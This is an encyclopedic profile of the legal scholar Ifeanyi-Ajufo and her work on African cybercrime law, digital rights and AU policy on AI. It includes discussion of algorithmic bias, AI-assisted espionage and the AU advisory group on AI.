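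The group mainly brings these members together to share methods and avoid paying for the same training twice. In an article for the GFCE (2025), Ifeanyi-Ajufo describes sessions on ransomware, cryptocurrencies, online child abuse and the use of AI regulation to prevent cybercrime. The group also held an event on African training needs during the UN treaty talks. In a separate programme with the AU, the forum brought together more than 30 member states to work out what help they needed. The article covers meetings and partners much more than results, such as improved laws or solved cases.

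It also says the forum wants countries to align their cybercrime laws with standards such as the Budapest Convention. This is in tension with Ifeanyi-Ajufo's complaint that African lawmakers copy Western statutes their institutions cannot apply. The two views are compatible if countries share definitions of crimes, which police need in order to cooperate, but design their own courts and procedures. The article does not discuss how countries could do this.

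Sources differ on when she became chair. Leeds Beckett University gives 1 September 2024, but INTERPOL (2023) named her as chair at a conference in October 2023. The GFCE (2020) appointed Joyce Hakmeh for 2020 to 2022, so Ifeanyi-Ajufo probably took over in 2022 or 2023, and the 2024 date may mark a second term. It is also unclear whether she is still chair. The GFCE team page listed her in January 2026, but by June the wording in her Chatham House profile was only that she "has led" in that capacity.

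### Commissioned research and British grants

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published her paper on mobile money in Ghana in September 2022. Mobile money lets people store and send funds through an account tied to a phone number, without a bank. Ghana enabled transfers between rival phone networks in 2018, and the number of accounts grew from 32.7 million in February 2020 to 40.9 million a year later. Ghana had only about 31 million people, so many must have held more than one account, which makes the growth a weaker measure of how many poor people gained access than it first seems.

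The paper found that crime, poor infrastructure and a lack of digital skills were holding back wider use. It also blamed government policy, including the digital identity system and a new tax on electronic transfers. Ghana abolished the tax in 2025 after years of public opposition, which supports the paper's criticism. The paper applies Ifeanyi-Ajufo's 2013 argument about trust to a real market, and adds that governments as well as fraudsters can drive people away from a technology.

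In May 2024 the Commonwealth Secretariat published her survey of cybercrime laws in all 56 Commonwealth countries. It found that the countries were at very different stages, and that some lacked adequate laws or strategies. These gaps can also hinder foreign investigations, because a country will often help only if the act is a crime under its own law. The survey therefore recommends making the laws more similar, but with protections for privacy, free expression and due process, because countries could otherwise adopt each other's worst provisions.

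The British Foreign Office has since funded two of her projects. The first, in October 2024, was to develop an African framework for peace and security in cyberspace. Four months earlier, she had asked the Security Council to encourage each region to develop such a framework. The second began in October 2025 and aims to "design and implement" a framework for deterring cybercrime across the AU. Leeds Beckett does not give the size of the grants or report any results.

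British funding carries risks that Ifeanyi-Ajufo herself warned about in 2023, when she said that outside help can bring foreign priorities and leave countries dependent. Britain is a party to the Budapest Convention and has an interest in which rules African states adopt. That doesn't make the work biased, and an AU adviser is better placed than a foreign consultant to resist pressure. But the AU would have more reason to trust the frameworks if the terms of the grants were public and African governments shared the cost.

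### Fellowships and current posts

The fellowships have mostly given Ifeanyi-Ajufo places to publish and people to talk to. She was a non-resident Technology and Human Rights Fellow at Harvard's Carr Center from September 2022 to 2024, and wrote a paper on technology dependence and race. She has been an associate fellow of the Africa Programme at Chatham House, a London think tank, since June 2023. BISA's *Digitalisation in Africa* lists her and a British Foreign Office official as giving the opening address at a workshop in Chatham House's building.

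Her latest fellowship was with EU Cyber Direct, a European Union project on cyber diplomacy. The project's *Launch of the EU:CD Fellowship 2026* lists her as one of ten fellows in a mostly online programme on cooperation between regions, due to run from December 2025 to June 2026.

| Post | Began | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-chair, AU cyber experts group | December 2019 | Held in June 2026 |
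| Technical adviser, AU advisory group on AI | November 2025 | Held in June 2026 |
| Associate fellow, Chatham House | June 2023 | Held in June 2026 |
| Chair, GFCE cybercrime group | By October 2023 | Listed in January 2026, unclear since |
| Fellow, EU Cyber Direct | By January 2026 | Due to end in June 2026 |
| Fellow, Carr Center | September 2022 | Ended in 2024 |

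## From digital rights to AI governance

Ifeanyi-Ajufo's work on artificial intelligence grew out of her earlier interests in inequality and security. In 2013 she wrote about digital technology as a benefit that poor people lacked. Ten years later she asked what happens when people have technology that was designed without them in mind.

### Discrimination and design

She took up this question in *Technology Dependence & Racial Inequality* (2023), a discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center. She starts from the view that the way companies design and deploy digital technologies harms people of certain races. She thinks this harm deserves more attention, alongside the usual concerns about privacy and free expression.

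Ifeanyi-Ajufo adds that racial inequality may also grow because people depend on technologies from "settings and cultures that give little recognition" to including all races. As a remedy, she proposes human rights by design, which means that companies should apply standards such as non-discrimination and equality while designing a product.

Facial analysis is an example of the problem. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

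Dependence makes such a fault worse because the user can't go elsewhere. For example, someone whose bank checks identities with imported face recognition software has to accept that software or go without an account. Still, she is right to say "perhaps", because dependence on foreign technology can't be the whole explanation. Black Americans have suffered from biased software made in their own country.

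One objection is that nobody can enforce a duty like this without legislation. Outsiders rarely see a product being designed, so a company can promise equality and change nothing. "Non-discrimination" is also an ambiguous goal for an engineer, because a program usually can't have both the same error rate for every group and scores that mean the same thing for every group. A legislature has a better claim than a company to choose between the two.

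The response to *Gender Shades* partly supports the objection. Within months, all three companies released versions that made far fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women, though no law required them to. But when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, they added Amazon, whose program was wrong about 31% of darker-skinned women. Publicity seems to have influenced the companies named in the first study but not the rest of the industry.

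Ifeanyi-Ajufo has since asked for legal duties herself, which leaves open whose law should impose them. In *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance of AI is not enough and that African states need stronger national and regional responses. But dependence on foreign companies weakens national law too, because a company may stop selling in a small country that imposes costly design rules.

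The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, and companies can't easily abandon the European market. If companies sell the same version everywhere, African users may benefit, but they would then depend on European rules as well as foreign products. A 2026 dissertation by A. Odubela, which Leeds Beckett University lists with Ifeanyi-Ajufo as an editor, describes this problem in data protection. Odubela argues that European influence has led many African countries to adopt rules that look compliant internationally but don't fit the AU's own aims.

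Public purchasing may be a more practical route. A government buying face recognition for its border posts can demand test results on its own population before it pays, and several governments buying together can demand more. This would not cover products that people buy for themselves, but it does not require a foreign legislature to act.

Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, argues in Tech Policy Press' *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* that the problem lies in an ideology of power and governance, not in "a handful of discriminatory technologies". Suppose a company fixes its face recognition so that it works equally well on everyone, and a government then uses it to identify protesters. The product now meets the non-discrimination standard, but the protesters are worse off than when it made mistakes. Human rights by design can deal with this only if it also covers privacy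 and freedom of assembly, and if designers are sometimes willing not to build the product.

### Women and technology

*Women and Cyber Rights in Africa* (2024), which Ifeanyi-Ajufo edited with Sebo Tladi, applies similar thinking to sex discrimination. Written entirely by African women, it draws on Afro-feminist theories, which start from African women's own circumstances, to discuss how new technologies deepen inequality. It covers low digital literacy, cybercrime that affects women differently from men, and policies that take too little account of either. These concerns go beyond design, since even a well-designed phone is of little use to a woman who hasn't been taught to use it safely.

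She was more specific about AI in a 2025 interview with Laura Wood of LexisNexis, a legal information company. In Leeds Beckett University's *Legal Tech*, she says women need AI tools that answer legal questions before they have to pay a lawyer. A woman might ask what counts as domestic abuse, whether her situation has precedents, or whether bringing a case is realistic. Ifeanyi-Ajufo points out that remote hearings during the pandemic made it easier for women with children to attend court.

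This is one of her most hopeful statements about AI, and it follows from her early work on access. The risk is bad advice. Chatbots have invented court cases, and judges have penalised lawyers who cited them. A lawyer knows how to check a citation, but a frightened woman asking about her husband may not. Still, many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, so the fair comparison is often with no advice at all. A tool that explained the local law and gave the phone number of a refuge would help even if it could not predict how a judge would rule.

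She wants developers to build security into these tools and to be accountable for it. Such security is particularly important for victims of abuse, whose partners may read their phones. When Wood asked her for an example of software that claimed to be gender neutral but was not, she could not think of one. She said instead that tools often suit the region where their developers work, and may fail elsewhere because lawyers there work differently.

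Her suggestion that platforms automatically block harmful language is harder to reconcile with the Carr Center paper. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that programs trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans. A filter meant to protect women could therefore silence some of them, so she would need to apply her own test to it first. The risk is probably greater in African languages, for which developers have less data.

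In the same interview she criticised law schools for imposing blanket bans on AI instead of discussing its ethical use. She also said that students learn contract law without hearing about smart contracts, agreements that a computer program carries out automatically. Law schools do have a reason to ban AI in some assessments, such as exams, because a teacher needs to know what the student can do alone, but that reason does not justify banning it from the whole course.

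### AI and cyber espionage

Her work on cybersecurity also led her to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Espionage* (2024), a chapter written with the legal scholar Wan Rosli, she examines how AI and other new technologies expand spying through computer networks. She and Rosli describe the threats as becoming "limitless", ask how the law should classify non-state actors, and consider how international rules on espionage might develop.

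AI could expand espionage because a language model can write convincing messages in a target's language and read stolen material, and can do so for thousands of targets. Spy agencies used to need people for both jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and State Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, an article on a New York University law journal's website, uses the North Korean group APT45 as its example. American prosecutors charged one North Korean intelligence operative, Rim Jong Hyok, with hacking hospitals, NASA and military bases. The case shows how varied the victims can be, but it is weak evidence about AI because the charges concern hacking and ransomware.

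Better evidence came a year after the chapter, in November 2025, when the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

International law has two main gaps here. The first is that no treaty bans espionage in peacetime. The Common African Position's strict view of sovereignty would make most cyber espionage unlawful, but Britain, for one, does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule. Most governments that object to foreign spying also spy on other countries.

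The second gap concerns state responsibility. A state generally answers for private hackers only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, which is hard to prove. Wan Rosli (2025), writing alone in *Waging Warfare Against States*, argues that anonymity and AI together allow larger attacks. This also makes the culprit harder to identify. Investigators have often taken an operation's size as a sign that a government was behind it, and that inference gets weaker as AI lets a small group do the work of an agency.

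Most African governments would therefore benefit more from being able to detect espionage than from a new rule against it, because a state can't accuse anyone of copying its files if it doesn't know who did it.

### The AU advisory group on AI

The AU began to treat AI as a security matter in the same year. On 13 June 2024, a week before Ifeanyi-Ajufo briefed the UN Security Council, the AU Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on the subject. In its *Communiqué* (2024), the council asked the AU Commission to set up an advisory group that would propose options for governing AI in Africa, including its military use, and report every six months. It also requested a comprehensive study and a common African position on AI, and told the AU's special rapporteur on cyberspace to prepare another on how the laws of war apply to AI.

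The Commission issued terms of reference in February 2025, and the group first met on 6 March, according to *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) by Amani Africa, a think tank in Addis Ababa that follows the Council's work. TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* reported that the group has nine members, who serve four-year terms. The Commission can renew the term, and the Council's secretariat handles the group's administration, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*.

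The first meeting brought together experts from Africa's five regions and representatives of two AU departments, a UN technology office and a network of think tanks. If each region and institution has one seat, only five of the nine members would be independent experts.

The chair is Samson Itodo, a Nigerian lawyer who runs Yiaga Africa, an organisation that promotes democracy. Itodo is best known for a campaign that lowered the minimum age for elected office in Nigeria. Itodo also spoke at the Council meeting that requested the group. According to Trust Radio's *Samson Itodo Appointed to African Union Advisory Group on AI*, the group is to propose ways of using AI in elections and in reconciliation after wars, and give guidance on data protection.

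Ifeanyi-Ajufo joined the group as technical adviser on 10 November 2025, eight months after its first meeting. Published reports do not list her among its nine members. The post suits her because the group needs someone who knows the AU's existing law on data and cyberspace. Nobody has published what the post involves or which parts of the group's work she handles.

The group has been slow. In October 2025, participants at a side event on military AI were still calling for a common African position, according to Tana Forum's *Tana Outcome Report 2025* (2025). The group met in Nairobi that December to discuss its plans, including the common position. On 16 April 2026, the Council noted "progress" on a policy brief and asked the Commission to speed up both the study and the common position, which it had requested 22 months earlier. Neither appears to have come out since. The Council also asked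 for "periodic" reports, without repeating the six-month interval.

Some delay is reasonable, because a common position needs the agreement of governments that differ widely, and a group that meets occasionally can't write one alone. But AI has changed a great deal in those 22 months, and a study of its effects in 2024 would already need rewriting.

The African Union Peace and Security Council's April *Communiqué* (2026) also calls for African "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the technology from data to finished systems, and for AI that works in African languages. Ministers wanted rules that respect "meaningful human control" and asked the Commission to speed up work on an African fund for AI. They supported policies that require companies to keep data locally, transfer technology and disclose source code.

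Ifeanyi-Ajufo has doubted that full data localisation is achievable, so the Council has gone further than its adviser on this point. Disclosure of source code would help a regulator enforce human rights by design in a conventional program, such as one that calculates a benefit payment, because the regulator could inspect what the company had built. It would show much less about a modern AI model, whose behaviour comes mostly from the data and training rather than from code that a person can read. Regulators would learn more by testing the model.

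The Council also supported Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI, a role AU leaders had given him in February. During the war in Tigray, his government left the region largely without phone and internet service for about two years. Ifeanyi-Ajufo had condemned this kind of wartime shutdown at the UN, and his government's record will make it harder for the AU to persuade anyone that its AI policy puts citizens first.

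Women's safety is the part of the agenda closest to her own writing. In March 2026 the Council told the advisory group to include women's issues in the common position, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By November the AU wanted governments to add AI threats and online abuse to their national plans on women, peace and security, according to Whitehead's *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (2026). Both decisions clearly overlap with her book, but many African campaigners had been asking for the same thing, and no source credits her with either decision.

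### Hopes and doubts about AI in security

The AU's leaders have expected a lot from AI. In March 2025, AU Commission chairperson Mahmoud Ali Youssouf told the Council that it could "revolutionise" the prediction and prevention of conflict (*Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*, 2025). He described systems that search social media, satellite images and economic data for signs of unrest, so that authorities can step in before violence starts. He also wanted AI to track terrorists and their money, and to detect fraud and analyse voting patterns in elections.

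He did mention risks, including deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), biased decisions and terrorists' use of AI. The last risk has since become more concrete. *Nigerian Jihadists Have 'Institutionalized' AI Use for Bombmaking and Combat Tactics* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a study which found that armed groups in Nigeria routinely use commercial chatbots for tasks from battlefield strategy to making bombs.

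Prediction is harder than Youssouf suggested, because outbreaks of violence are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 districts will see serious violence next month. A system that catches nine of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the peaceful districts will also raise about 50 false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the response is to send a mediator, but sending soldiers or cutting off the internet could cause the unrest the system was meant to prevent.

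Amani Africa's director, Solomon Ayele Dersso, and researcher Previne Habu are more cautious. In *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), they argue that the Council was at first optimistic about AI and began to take a more realistic view only in April 2026. They want it to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and drones, job losses, and the electricity and water that data centres use on a continent where nearly half the people have no electricity. They also worry about facial recognition and other tools of "digital authoritarian" government.

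Dersso and Habu differ from Youssouf mainly in including governments among those who might misuse AI. Youssouf's examples mostly involve terrorists, criminals and people who spread disinformation. Software that finds extremists on social media can also find the organisers of a peaceful march. African governments' record on internet shutdowns suggests that some would use it that way, so Dersso and Habu have the stronger argument.

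They also warn that different parts of the AU are making AI policy separately. The AU already had a continental AI strategy, and its development agency had written a separate white paper. In April 2026, five days after the Council's meeting, a seminar that the Commission helped organise in Morocco adopted a plan on AI and elections, according to the African Union's *Peace Dividends* (2026). Dersso and Habu suggest building on the Malabo Convention, where Ifeanyi-Ajufo's knowledge would be most useful.

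Ifeanyi-Ajufo's position depends on who is using the technology. She sounds closer to Youssouf when she talks about AI that helps a woman understand her rights, and closer to Dersso and Habu when she criticises what governments do in the name of security. The latest evidence is thin because she mainly asked the questions in Chatham House's *Africa Aware* (2026), a podcast from March. She and Lisa Musumba interviewed Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, and Neema Lugangira, who founded a network of African parliamentarians on internet governance, about how digital technology could bring more widely shared growth.

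She has made no known public statement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), autonomous weapons or the loss of human control over AI. Her chapter in a book with "autonomous weapons" in its title is about espionage. The omission is understandable, since she is a lawyer who works on data, crime and rights. But the advisory group has to propose rules for military AI, and the Council has already endorsed "meaningful human control" without defining it. The group will have to decide, for example, whether a soldier is really in control if they have ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer.
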